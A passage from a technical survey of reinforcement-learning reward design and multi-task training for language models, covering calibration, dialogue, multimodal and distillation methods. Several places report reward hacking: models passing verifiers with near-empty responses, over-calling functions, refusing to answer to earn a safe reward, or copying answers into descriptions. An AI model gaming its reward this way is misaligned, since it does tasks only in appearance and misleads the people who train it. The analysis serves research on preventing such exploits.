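| 3B Instruct, MATH500 | 68.7%, 0.059 | 66.4%, 0.069 | 67.9%, 0.030 |
| 7B Base, MATH500 | 75.0%, 0.043 | 72.7%, 0.020 | 75.1%, 0.032 |
| 7B Base, GSM8K | 88.9%, 0.037 | 87.8%, 0.030 | 89.7%, 0.039 |
| 7B Base, AIME | 9.4%, 0.092 | 8.2%, 0.094 | 9.5%, 0.126 |
| 7B Instruct, MATH500 | 78.6%, 0.031 | 76.6%, 0.032 | 77.3%, 0.040 |
| 7B Instruct, GSM8K | 89.8%, 0.032 | 82.4%, 0.125 | 89.1%, 0.032 |
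| 7B Instruct, AIME | 11.9%, 0.132 | 12.1%, 0.094 | 12.9%, 0.096 |

The outcome-conditioned baseline gave higher accuracy than the group mean every time, though the group mean had lower calibration error in five of the seven rows. A model can get a low calibration error by stating its average accuracy after every answer, so a low error alone is weak evidence that it can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Neither block method clearly beat RLCR, which needs no blocks.

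The advantage of separate blocks is clearer when the designer picks a less fortunate formula. Pavlenko and colleagues replaced the confidence reward with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Added to the correctness reward, this often produced a model that refused to answer and stated a confidence near zero. The arithmetic explains why. An honest attempt with probability $p$ of being right earns on average

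$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is negative unless $p$ is above about 65%, while a refusal earns almost exactly zero. The same calculation for RLCR's reward gives $p^2$, so an honest attempt never does worse than a refusal. With separate blocks, refusing earns the solution nothing, whatever the confidence formula. The 7B base model trained that way reached 76.7% on MATH500, although it needed 1,024 training steps, and the version with the original formula had reached 75.1% in 512.

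### Single turns and whole dialogues

A conversation divides into turns, but some results, such as whether a patient agrees to take a pill, may only become clear at the end. Song and colleagues used Turn-Trajectory Group Relative Policy Optimization (T²-GRPO), which rewards both individual turns and the whole conversation, to train their model to talk with dementia patients. For each scenario, the policy holds ten conversations of up to ten turns with a simulated patient. A language model scores each whole conversation for progress on the care task, the caregiver's manner and the patient's final state.

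The turn rewards need no judge. The simulator labels the patient's behaviour after every turn, for example as crying or pushing the caregiver away, and fixed rules convert the labels into levels of distress and resistance from 0 to 3. The reward for each turn is the drop in each level since the previous turn. Rewarding the drop avoids penalising the caregiver for a patient who was upset from the start.

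T²-GRPO replaces each reward with its rank in the group, spaced evenly from −1 to 1. It adds up the ranks for the whole conversation and for the turn:

$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{traj}}+\alpha A_{i,t}^{\text{turn}}$$

with $\alpha=1$ in the experiments. Song and colleagues chose ranks because most turns change nothing, and one success can then give all the tied turns a negative advantage. Ranks don't fully prevent this. If nine turns earn 0 and one earns 1, standardising gives −0.33 and +3.00, while ranking gives −0.11 and +1.00. The ties still lose out in the same proportion, only with smaller numbers.

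The turn rewards also have the baseline problem that Pavlenko and colleagues describe. T²-GRPO compares the fifth turn of one conversation with the fifth turn of the others, regardless of what happened earlier. A caregiver who has already calmed the patient cannot reduce distress any further, so they rank below one whose patient has only just stopped crying. The scores for the whole conversation probably offset some of this.

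Claude Opus 4.7 judged the trained models on 200 new scenarios with the same simulator. The table starts with GRPO and GDPO, then adds the parts of T²-GRPO, including the safety veto described earlier.

| Method | Care quality | Handling of patient's state | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.67 | 0.63 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 0.71 | 7.6% |
| GDPO + turn rewards | 0.78 | 0.81 | 7.1% |
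| GDPO + veto | 0.72 | 0.69 | 2.8% |
| GDPO + turn rewards + ranks | 0.82 | 0.84 | 6.8% |
| T²-GRPO (all three) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 2.1% |

Turn rewards helped most with the patient's emotional state, which is close to what they measure. Human raters, including caregivers, also preferred T²-GRPO's dialogues, but the raters read transcripts of simulated conversations, and a real patient may not respond as the simulator does.

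Song and colleagues object to GDPO's treatment of safety as one of five normalised scores, because good results on the other four can outweigh a violation. Normalising also magnifies rare outcomes, so the penalty shrinks as violations become more common. In a group of ten conversations, a single violation gets −3.00 on the safety score, five violations get −1.00 each, and ten get no penalty. The veto gives each flagged conversation −16, however many are flagged, and an unflagged one cannot score below −5.

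The fall from 7.6% to 2.8% when only the veto is added to GDPO is good evidence for the veto, though Song and colleagues did not try GDPO with a heavier weight on safety. Their GRPO baseline was also lenient, since it subtracted only 5 points for a violation when a conversation's scores could total 20. The veto does not assign credit to individual turns. It applies −16 to all of them, including any turns before the violation that were kind and sensible.

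### Separate rewards for perception and reasoning

Models often reach the right answer to a question about an image for the wrong visual reason. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model chose the correct option in a physics problem after mistaking two repelling magnets for an attracting pair. In *Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the images in two test sets with mismatched ones. Untrained models still correctly answered 22% to 28% of the questions they had got right with the original images, though some of those answers must be lucky guesses.

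One remedy is to have the policy describe the image before reasoning, then test whether a model can answer from the description alone. In Li, Yu and colleagues' *Vision-SR1* (2025), that model is the policy itself. If the answer is right, the description receives a reward, with its own advantage and KL penalty. Twenty training steps on a 7B model took about 13 hours, compared with 10.5 hours for GRPO.

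Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, give the test to a separate 14B text-only model. Their method, MoCA, adds the description's reward to the answer's reward. If the final answer is wrong, it then adjusts the advantage of the description's tokens so that the penalty is smaller if the description passed the test and larger if it failed. The accurate reading in the first dosing response would therefore get a smaller penalty for the bad arithmetic.

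The table averages the scores they report on three tests that depend mostly on perception and three that depend mostly on reasoning.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Perception | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.8 | 48.0 |
| Told to use separate blocks, untrained | 71.0 | 45.2 |
| Trained on answers only | 77.4 | 53.5 |
| Trained on the sum of both rewards | 80.0 | 53.1 |
| MoCA | 82.6 | 53.3 |

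Adding the second reward improved perception by 2.6 points, and directing blame to the right tokens added another 2.6. Reasoning hardly changed.

This is good evidence that the descriptions became more useful, but it doesn't establish that they became more accurate. "10 ml, up to three times a day" also leads to 30 ml, so the second dosing response would pass the test despite misreading the chart. Wang and colleagues found that the test's results matched human annotators' judgments on 86% of 979 descriptions. But the annotators judged whether the text was sufficient to deduce the known answer, and a description that contains a misreading can still be sufficient.

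Jiang and colleagues keep the usual reward but change how strongly it affects each token. Their method, SRPO, compares a description token's probability given the original image with its probability when parts of the image are masked. A token that is twice as likely with the full image starts with a weight of 2 if the response's advantage is positive and 0.5 if it is negative. The lower weight reduces the penalty on good observations in failed responses. *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that simply emphasising visual tokens would penalise them more whenever later reasoning goes wrong.

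On a 7B model, SRPO averaged 55.0 across nine tests, compared with 50.8 for GRPO. But SRPO's weights are always positive, so a misreading in a response with a positive advantage still becomes more likely. The misreading may also get extra weight, because it can depend on the image as much as an accurate reading does.

Li and colleagues report that Vision-SR1 reduces reliance on language shortcuts, which bears more directly on the question than a gain in accuracy does. Separate rewards seem to improve visual skills, but the evidence that they reduce answers based on misreadings is weaker. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) finds that the accuracy of final answers and the faithfulness of the visual steps can diverge. A convincing test would therefore compare descriptions with their images before and after training, and count how many correct answers rely on a false description.

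### The costs of splitting a response

Rewarding parts of a response separately requires boundaries between them, and a fixed format can hurt performance by itself. Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use separate blocks lowered both averages in the table by almost 3 points, though training then recovered the drop. *VisRAG2.0* (2025), which answers questions from several images, requires four tagged stages and checks the evidence from each image, so it needs reference labels as well as final answers. *PDCR* (Yoo, 2026) avoids labelling the parts by clustering steps according to how much each depends on the image. It then normalises rewards within each cluster, so that the many textual steps don't distort the signal for the few visual ones.

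Even when a reward acts on exactly the right part of the text, it can update the wrong part of the model. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) points out that the same advantage can update both the vision encoder, which processes the image, and the language model. If the reasoning is bad, the update may also penalize an encoder that supplied the right information.

A policy can also exploit the boundaries between parts of a response. If it writes "the answer is 30 ml" in its description, a text-only model can pass the test by copying that answer. Wang and colleagues penalise descriptions above a limit such as 800 tokens, but this wouldn't prevent the copying because an answer takes up only a few tokens.

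Rewards for individual blocks can also create bad incentives. In another experiment, Pavlenko and colleagues had a model attempt each problem twice. The second attempt earned 1 if it was right, 0.1 if it was wrong but different from the first, and 0 if it repeated a wrong answer. Suppose the first answer has a 15% chance of being right and the best alternative has an 8% chance. Repeating the first answer earns 0.15 on average, while switching to the less likely answer earns 0.172.

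Some objectives, such as tone, brevity and consistency, depend on the whole response rather than any single block. A reply to a worried parent can have an accurate description, sound reasoning and an honest statement of confidence, and still seem cold. A designer can add an advantage for such objectives to every block, as T²-GRPO adds its conversation scores to every turn, but then a warm opening gets the same penalty as a curt ending.

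## Should tasks be trained together, in sequence or in separate models?

A general assistant has to learn many tasks, such as answering dosing questions, fixing code, planning trips and writing stories. A developer can train one model on all of them together, using a mixture of prompts, or on one task after another. The developer can also train a separate specialist for each task and combine the specialists afterwards.

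### How tasks differ

Each task has its own scorer, and a policy can exploit each one in a different way. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases from a 32-billion-parameter model that T-Tech built to serve more than 200 internal applications. When a verifier checked whether responses followed instructions about form, the model learned to pass with almost empty responses. When it was rewarded for exactly matching a reference function call, it learned to call a function whenever it was unclear whether one was needed. In general chat, its responses became long-winded.

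The researchers used a different fix for each problem. For the first, they penalised responses that passed the verifier but scored lower on a reward model than a stronger model's typical answer. For function calls, they left the reward unchanged and added prompts for which no function was relevant. For chat, they penalised length relative to a stronger model's answer to the same prompt.

Some tasks also take more compute to train than others. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), 400 training updates on programming problems took 6,404 GPU-hours, while 400 on science questions took 1,141. Programs take longer to generate and score than science answers.

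Tasks also differ in the size of their gradients. GRPO's standardising evens out the advantages between tasks, but the update multiplies each advantage by the gradient of the response's log-probability, which standardising does not change. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, measured these gradients while training three small models on equal shares of each task. On a 7B model, the squared gradient for programming was up to 15 times that for competition mathematics, yet programming was among the tasks that improved least.

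Among three sets of mathematics problems, basic arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times as large as the others. This corresponds to a gradient about 5.7 times as large, which has the same effect as a learning rate 5.7 times as high. Its gradients remained larger after the model had stopped improving much at arithmetic. Differences in advantage, reward and length did not explain why they were larger.

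Gradient size is a poor guide to which tasks will benefit most from training. Wu and colleagues sampled tasks more often when their gradients were larger, which would raise average accuracy if large gradients marked the tasks with most left to learn. Average accuracy instead fell in five of six comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.7 points. On the 7B model, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 50.7% on programming but fell from 59% to 53% on Countdown, a number puzzle. Wu and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether equalising the gradients would help.

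### Training on everything at once

Joint training draws each batch from all the tasks. It needs only one run, and skills learned on one task can carry over to another. *To Mix or To Merge* compares joint training with separate specialist models under controlled conditions, using copies of a 4B Qwen3 model that had already learned from 14 million example responses. One copy trained on five domains together for 1,000 updates. Five other copies trained on one domain each for 400 updates, and a sixth then learned from those five by distillation (explained below).

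| Test | Before | Specialist in that domain | Joint | Specialists combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 56.0 | 77.7 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| Average of nine tests | 48.0 | – | 61.2 | 61.6 |

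Joint training and separate specialists performed equally well, but joint training took 10,051 GPU-hours, while training and distilling the specialists took 17,230. When each specialist was trained for only 200 updates to make the compute similar, joint training scored 4.15 points higher on average.

Training on one domain also showed little sign of harming others. Training only on mathematics raised the GPQA score to 58.5, above the science specialist's 53.8, and training only on instructions raised the AIME score from 56.0 to 67.8. Tool use was the exception, since training on any other single domain did not improve it. But when the mixture included tool use, the jointly trained model did better at it than the tool-use specialist.

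The joint model became much worse at judging its own responses, an ability that no reward covered. *To Mix or To Merge* tested this by having each model judge its responses after reading the full reasoning behind them. The average score was 83.3 for the model before reinforcement learning, 81.0 for the combined specialists and 58.1 for the joint model, which scored only 27.5 on instruction following. Mixing the domains may not be the whole cause, because the joint model trained for more than twice as many updates as any specialist, and each model judged a different set of responses.

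Tsymboi and colleagues found more interference. They trained separate specialists for general chat, instruction following and function calling, merged the three, and compared the result with joint training on the same data.

| Method | Chat, in-house test | Instructions, Russian | Function calls, English | Function calls, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged specialists | 69.6 | 79.9 | 72.3 | 66.0 |
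| Joint | 70.3 | 77.0 | 70.4 | 60.9 |
| Joint, after chat training, 1.7 times the budget | 70.5 | 78.6 | 72.1 | 65.3 |

Joint training did slightly better on chat but clearly worse on Russian function calls. A preliminary stage of chat training and a larger budget nearly closed the gap. Interference was worse on an 8B model, where training on instructions and function calls together raised the instruction score from 73.1 to 80.1 but lowered English function calling from 61.2 to 54.5. Adding the chat reward restored function calling but lowered the instruction score to 68.7, below where it began.

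Tsymboi and colleagues conclude that balancing domains in joint training is a fragile search that a developer must repeat for each new skill. That is fair for their setting, but *To Mix or To Merge* pooled its datasets and had no such trouble. The learned reward for chat does not seem to fully explain the difference. All five domains in *To Mix or To Merge* had verifiable rewards, but the 8B model in the Tsymboi study lost its ability to call functions even when trained with only the two verifiable rewards. The models also differed in language and in whether they reasoned at length before answering, and neither study varied these factors.

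### One task after another

Training in stages lets a developer choose settings for each task, whereas tasks trained together have to share one learning rate. *CARE-RL* (Zhang, Wu and Lu, 2026) limited responses to 1,024 tokens when training on instructions and chat and to 2,048 for mathematics, and its learning rate was five times as high for mathematics as for chat.

A model trained in sequence can forget what it learned earlier. Once the chat stage begins, no reward maintains its instruction following, and any update that improves chat can overwrite it. Zhang and colleagues followed a 4B Qwen3 model through three ordinary training stages. Each figure below averages two or three tests.

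| Checkpoint | Mathematics | Chat | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 | 37.9 | 28.7 |
| After instructions | 52.7 | 36.8 | 38.6 |
| After chat | 48.1 | 43.4 | 36.9 |
| After mathematics | 62.3 | 42.1 | 36.7 |

Instruction following lost 1.9 of the 9.9 points it had gained. Chat training also lowered the model's mathematics score by 4.6 points, which it more than recovered in the last stage.

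The order of training affects which skill suffers. The model averaged 62.3 on mathematics and 42.1 on chat when mathematics came last, and 60.3 and 44.9 when chat came last. The overall average was 48.3 either way. The sharpest loss, which these averages don't show, was in creative writing. The untrained model scored 45.0 and the model that finished with chat scored 48.1, but the model that finished with mathematics scored 39.8, lower than before training, even though it had also gone through a chat stage.

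#### CARE-RL

CARE-RL changes two parts of staged training: the judge for open-ended prompts and the way later stages update the model.

The judge reads the prompt and picks one of two ways to score the responses. For a story, it lists aspects to consider, such as coherence and style, and gives a single overall score. For a travel plan, it writes a rubric of requirements that it can check separately, such as the budget and the dates. In both cases, it scores every response to the prompt under the same scheme so that the scores are comparable. The judge is an 8B model trained on 10,000 examples of scoring by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

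On JudgeBench, a test of judges, it was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% when always using a rubric and 62.7% when always scoring holistically. Choosing the right scheme for each prompt probably doesn't explain all of that gain, because even a perfect chooser would reach only 88% if the two fixed schemes made independent errors, and a real chooser is unlikely to come within three points of that. Training on a stronger model's judgements may account for much of the rest.

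The second part damps updates that would undo earlier learning. After each stage, CARE-RL takes the change in each layer's parameters and extracts its main directions, enough to cover 95% of the change as measured by squared singular values. In later stages, it splits each proposed update $\delta$ into movement along these old directions $Q_i$ and a remainder $\delta_\perp$ that is at right angles to them all:

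$$\tilde\delta=\delta_\perp+1.2\sum_{s_i>0}s_iQ_i+0.2\sum_{s_i<0}s_iQ_i$$

Here $s_i$ is how far the update moves along direction $i$, with negative values for backward movement. Suppose an update in the mathematics stage moves 3 units backwards along a direction from the instruction stage and 4 units in a new direction. CARE-RL reduces the backward movement to 0.6 units and leaves the movement in the new direction unchanged. If the update had moved 3 units forwards along the old direction, CARE-RL would have increased that to 3.6. The extra calculation adds less than 1% overhead to training.

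The table gives the average over eight tests for two models.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.8 | 41.4 |
| Joint | 44.2 | 47.8 |
| Stages, chat last | 44.9 | 48.3 |
| Stages, mathematics last | 44.7 | 48.3 |
| Joint, with conflicting gradients adjusted | 45.9 | 49.3 |
| Stages with distillation | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| CARE-RL | 47.9 | 50.7 |

On Qwen3-4B, adding only the new judge raised the average score for staged training from 48.3 to 49.4, and adding only damping raised it to 49.5. Damping alone still scored slightly below staged training with distillation, so CARE-RL needs both parts to keep its lead.

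Damping seems to work as Zhang and colleagues intend. CARE-RL lost an average of 0.7 points on earlier domains. When they stopped suppressing backwards movement but kept the stretching, the loss rose to 2.1. Blocking all movement along old directions reduced the loss to 0.4 but left the overall average at 48.7, because the model could no longer build on what it had learned. CARE-RL's lead of about one point over distillation is less certain, since they report only one random seed and no repeated training runs. They also tried only one order of domains.

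### Merging the weights of specialists

A developer who trains specialists avoids both interference and forgetting during training, but has to turn several models into one afterwards. The quickest way is to combine their parameters directly. If every specialist began from the same model $\theta_0$, the merged model is

$$\theta=\theta_0+\sum_k\lambda_k(\theta_k-\theta_0)$$

where $\theta_k$ is specialist $k$ and $\lambda_k$ sets how much of its change to keep. No further training is necessary.

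A plain average of five specialists' parameters keeps only a fifth of the change that training made to each. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the model merged this way averaged 53.7 on the nine tests, compared with 48.0 before reinforcement learning. Ties-merging, which discards small changes and resolves conflicts where specialists changed a parameter in opposite directions, averaged 61.0, almost level with joint training. Merging just the mathematics and programming specialists gave a score of 80.3 on the mathematics test AIME 2024, compared with 77.7 for the mathematics specialist alone, but lowered the score on one programming test by 4.6 points.

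The order in which models are merged can affect the result. Tsymboi and colleagues used SLERP, which moves from one set of weights to another along an arc and can combine only two models at a time. Merging the instruction and function-calling specialists first and adding chat afterwards gave 65.7 on Russian function calls, while merging instructions with chat first gave 61.3 with the same coefficients. They found the best order by trying all three, but each trial requires only an evaluation. Adding a new skill means training one more specialist and searching again for good coefficients.

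### Distillation from several teachers

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. In the simplest version, each specialist writes responses in its own domain and the student learns to imitate them. *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) calls this off-policy distillation. The student learns only to continue text that a specialist wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including mistakes that a specialist would rarely make.

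On-policy distillation trains the student on its own responses instead. For each prompt, the student writes a response, and the specialist for that domain assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt and the response so far, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. A developer can get nearly the same effect by giving each token the advantage $\log\pi_T-\log\pi_\theta$.

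Suppose a student model answering the parent's question reads the wrong row of the chart and writes "5", a token to which it gives probability 0.6 and the specialist gives 0.06. The token gets an advantage of $\ln(0.06/0.6) = \ln 0.1$, or about −2.3. If both models give the phrase about the daily limit the same probability, that phrase gets an advantage of zero. GRPO would have given both the same negative advantage. Distillation thus assigns credit token by token, without a designer having to divide the response into blocks.

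It also replaces the many scorers with one kind of signal. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that learned from seven specialists with all verifier rewards switched off. The specialists' rewards still matter, because the student can inherit any flaw that a specialist learned from its reward.

Teachers can be too different from the student to help. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures how much the student's and the teacher's most likely next tokens overlap. Where overlap is low, the teacher favours continuations to which the student gives little probability, and the student learns from it less easily. The teachers in *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) all began from one base model, partly to reduce this mismatch. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) combines both approaches to specialists by merging their weights to create the student and then using them as its teachers.

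A student that matches its teacher perfectly has nothing more to learn from it. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, argue that this makes a small teacher a limit on a larger student. Their method keeps the verifier's reward as the goal and uses the teacher only to speed up learning. It compares the teacher before and after its own reinforcement learning to find a direction $d$, then enlarges the part of the student's gradient $g$ that lies along it:

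$$\tilde g=g+\lambda\,(d\cdot g)\,d$$

If the verifier's gradient points against $d$, the formula enlarges that too, so the student can move away from a teacher that is wrong. With four 4B specialists in logic and puzzle tasks and an 8B student, the method reached the specialists' level in 55% fewer updates than joint training and eventually passed all four. That count excludes the updates that trained the specialists, so the method saves updates for a developer who already has small specialists, but not necessarily for one who must train them first.

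A student trained by ordinary distillation can also outperform its teacher. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the distilled student scored 80.6 on AIME 2024, while its mathematics teacher scored 77.7. The student probably benefited from its other four teachers.

### What developers have chosen

*To Mix or To Merge* lists DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 as models that learned several domains together, and GLM-4.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as models built from specialists. It adds that most such developers offered no detailed comparison of the two approaches. By 2026, according to Park and colleagues, DeepSeek was also distilling several domain teachers into one student, a change from its method for R1. Most of the controlled evidence on whether such a change helps comes from academic tests on much smaller models.

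Training in stages can also be combined with specialist models. *CARE-RL* describes how this is done in Nemotron-Cascade 2, NVIDIA's successor to a model trained in stages. After each stage, the best checkpoint for each domain becomes a teacher, and before the next stage begins, distillation restores what the model has lost. This recipe was Zhang and colleagues' strongest baseline, beating training in stages alone by 1.5 points on Qwen3-4B and by 2.0 points on Qwen2.5-7B.

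Other reports give reasons for choosing specialists. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) says its developers found it hard to get good performance across domains with joint training. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) argues that joint training has to reconcile competing updates and that the result of staged training may depend on the order of the stages. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with two teachers, one for reasoning and tool use and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation, and notes that developers can train and test each teacher separately.

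KMed-31B also uses a different training signal, which scores each token by how much more likely it is under the specialist teacher than under the teacher's base model. This isolates what the teacher learned from its domain training. In ordinary distillation, the student also copies habits the teacher had before that training.

Beam's reason may explain the popularity of specialists better than benchmark results do. Separate teams can work in parallel, and one team can repair a flawed reward without retraining everything. When Tsymboi and colleagues found three ways their model exploited its rewards, they could fix each in a separate run. These are good reasons for a large organisation to pay for extra training, even if joint training would produce an equally good model.

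### Keeping more than one policy

Some researchers train several policies and combine them only during generation. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, do this when several rewards score the same response. Their method, PRISM, trains a positive policy for each reward and one negative policy that learns what failure on any of the rewards looks like. All the policies share one language model, and a short learned prefix selects which one it uses.

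To choose each token, PRISM combines the policies' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities:

$$z^*=\sum_k\alpha_k z_k^+-\gamma z^-$$

with the weights $\alpha_k$ adding up to $1+\gamma$. Suppose there are two rewards and every weight is 1. A token with logits of 2 and 1 under the positive policies and −1 under the negative policy gets 4. Another with the same positive logits but 3 under the negative policy gets 0. The model has to process the text once for each policy, so two rewards require three times the computation, although running the passes in parallel limits the delay.

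Liang and colleagues tested PRISM on science questions, with rewards for correctness and format. The largest gain was on a 1.5B version of DeepSeek-R1, whose overall score rose from 45.0 with GDPO to 62.7 with PRISM. Most of that gain came from format. On GPQA, the share of responses in the right format rose from 26% to 81%, while accuracy rose from 28% to 33%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

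PRISM's reported 8.0-point lead on Qwen2.5-1.5B seems to contain an error. The paper gives PRISM's GPQA average as 58.45, but the three scores it should average, 87.95, 29.24 and 25.67, give 47.62. Correcting this reduces the lead to about 2.6 points. On Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM led the best alternative by 0.6 points.

PRISM also separates the rewards less than its title suggests. Each positive policy trains the shared language model as well as its own prefix, so gradients from different rewards still update the same parameters. Liang and colleagues block only the negative policy's updates to the shared model.

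*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (Zhang, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) keeps the policies more separate. Its algorithm starts with a few policies and a stream of requests, each with its own weights $w$ on the objectives. For each request, it estimates every policy's weighted return and sends the resulting training example to the policy with the highest estimate. Each policy is updated only on the examples it receives. After training, the algorithm picks the best policy for the given weights. Mixing policies could not do better, because a mixture only averages their returns.

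How much routing helps should depend on how much the best policies differ. Zhang and colleagues measure this difference with a conflict coefficient $\Gamma$, which is 0 if the best policies for all preferences behave alike and at most $K-1$ if there are $K$ such policies. They prove that the total shortfall from the best possible return over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{(1+\Gamma)\,T}$. In a synthetic test with two goals, routing made no difference when the goals coincided and $\Gamma$ was 0. It reduced the shortfall by 6 units when the goals were an intermediate distance apart, and by 36 units at the widest separation, where $\Gamma$ was 1.0.

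On ten robot tasks, routing achieved a success rate of 85.6%, compared with 82.0% for the best alternative. The gains for language models were much smaller. The table shows the hypervolume, the measure described earlier of combined progress on all objectives, for two small models and two preference datasets.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, HelpSteer2 | Qwen3-1.7B, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.2-1B, HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.2-1B, UltraFeedback |
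|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Several, random assignment | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Several, routed | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Only the first column shows a clear benefit over assigning examples at random. Zhang and colleagues also mention a 17% improvement on language model benchmarks, but that figure matches the result from their synthetic environment, where hypervolume rose from 0.48 to 0.56.

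Between one model for everything and one model per task, a developer could train related tasks together and keep the others apart. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation*, give a simple test for whether two tasks belong together. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the returns from training on each task alone, and $R_{\{i,j\}}$ is the average return from training on both, then the pair suffers from negative transfer when

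$$R_{\{i,j\}}<\tfrac12(R_i+R_j)$$

Twenty tasks have about a million possible subsets, far too many to train on each. One method instead trains once on all the tasks, uses the gradients at that point to estimate the results of further training on random subsets, and groups the tasks whose subsets do best. This takes up to 26 times less computation than training on the subsets in full. The estimates are accurate only near the shared starting point. The error was about 2% or less when the parameters moved by up to 1%, but reached 10% when they moved by about 5%. So far the evidence comes from small networks on robot and control tasks, with ten tasks at a time.

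## How is work with images, video and sound rewarded?

Most of the tasks compared so far have text answers, which a program can often check against a known answer. Visual tasks can also require boxes around objects, start and end times for events in a video, long descriptions, or new pictures. Each kind of output needs its own scorer, and these scorers make different mistakes.

### Scorers for each kind of output

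To locate an object, a model usually gives the corners of a box around it. The standard score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box $\hat b$ and the correct box $b$ share, divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\mathrm{area}(\hat b\cap b)}{\mathrm{area}(\hat b\cup b)}$$

Suppose a model has to mark the row for a 20 kg child on the dosing chart. The correct box is 100 pixels wide and 20 high, and the model's box is the same size but 5 pixels too low. The boxes share 100 × 15 = 1,500 pixels and together cover 2,000 + 2,000 − 1,500 = 2,500, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.60. The same calculation works for time. If an event lasts from second 10 to second 20 of a video and the model answers 12 to 22, the intervals share 8 of the 12 seconds they cover together, so the IoU is 0.67.

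*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two vision-language models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, bases the reward for reading text in images on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's text into the correct text. The reward is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. A model that reads "7.5 ml" as "75 ml" makes one error in six characters and scores 0.83, although the dose is ten times too high. The harmless misreading "7.5 mL" gets the same score.

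Developers can score transcripts of speech in a similar way, usually by counting wrong, missing and extra words. Scoring an open-ended description of a sound requires a judge that can process the recording. None of the training systems described below rewards work with sound.

For questions about charts, the GLM reward accepts numbers within a tolerance. It checks text answers for an exact match and, if there isn't one, uses a language model to judge whether the meanings agree. Its developers also turned multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank questions, because a random guess among four options would be rewarded a quarter of the time. Where they could, they chose tasks with definite answers, such as finding when something happens in a video, over tasks that are hard to grade strictly, such as video captioning.

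### Why thresholds and scales do not carry over

A reward rule that works for one kind of output can fail on another. "43" and "43.0" are the same answer to a mathematics problem, but one of them is wrong if the task is to copy what is printed. A 5% tolerance is reasonable for reading the height of a bar in a chart, but it would accept 1950 for 2020 if applied to years, and the GLM reward makes an exception for them.

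Even within one task, the same IoU threshold can be stricter for some boxes than for others. The 5-pixel error that gave an IoU of 0.60 on a thin row gives 0.90 on a box 100 pixels square, so a threshold of 0.75 would reject the first box and accept the second.

*One RL to See Them All* (2025), from the company MiniMax, explains that setting this threshold too loosely gives similar rewards to many rough boxes, while setting it too strictly gives almost no reward early in training. Its reward equals the IoU if the IoU reaches the threshold and zero otherwise, and the threshold rises in three stages until only near-exact boxes earn anything. The table gives the GRPO advantages for four boxes with IoUs of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

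| Rule | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if IoU is at least 0.5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 if IoU is at least 0.95 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| IoU if at least 0.5 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| IoU if at least 0.85 | 0, 0, 0, 0.9 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

The loose threshold is a serious problem only for a pass-or-fail reward. When the reward is the IoU itself, GRPO's standardisation already separates the rough boxes from the good ones, and raising the threshold mainly concentrates the reward on the best box.

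The MiniMax system, V-Triune, handles the variety of scorers by attaching instructions to each training example. These instructions specify which verifier to use, how to weight its parts and which dataset the example came from. A developer can therefore add a task without rewriting the training program.

### Combining a verifier with a reward model

Some datasets mix questions that a rule can check with questions that it can't. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* uses a verifier for the first kind and a reward model for the second, then adds two behavioural rewards:

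$$R=R^{\text{accuracy}}+R^{\text{length}}+R^{\text{format}}$$

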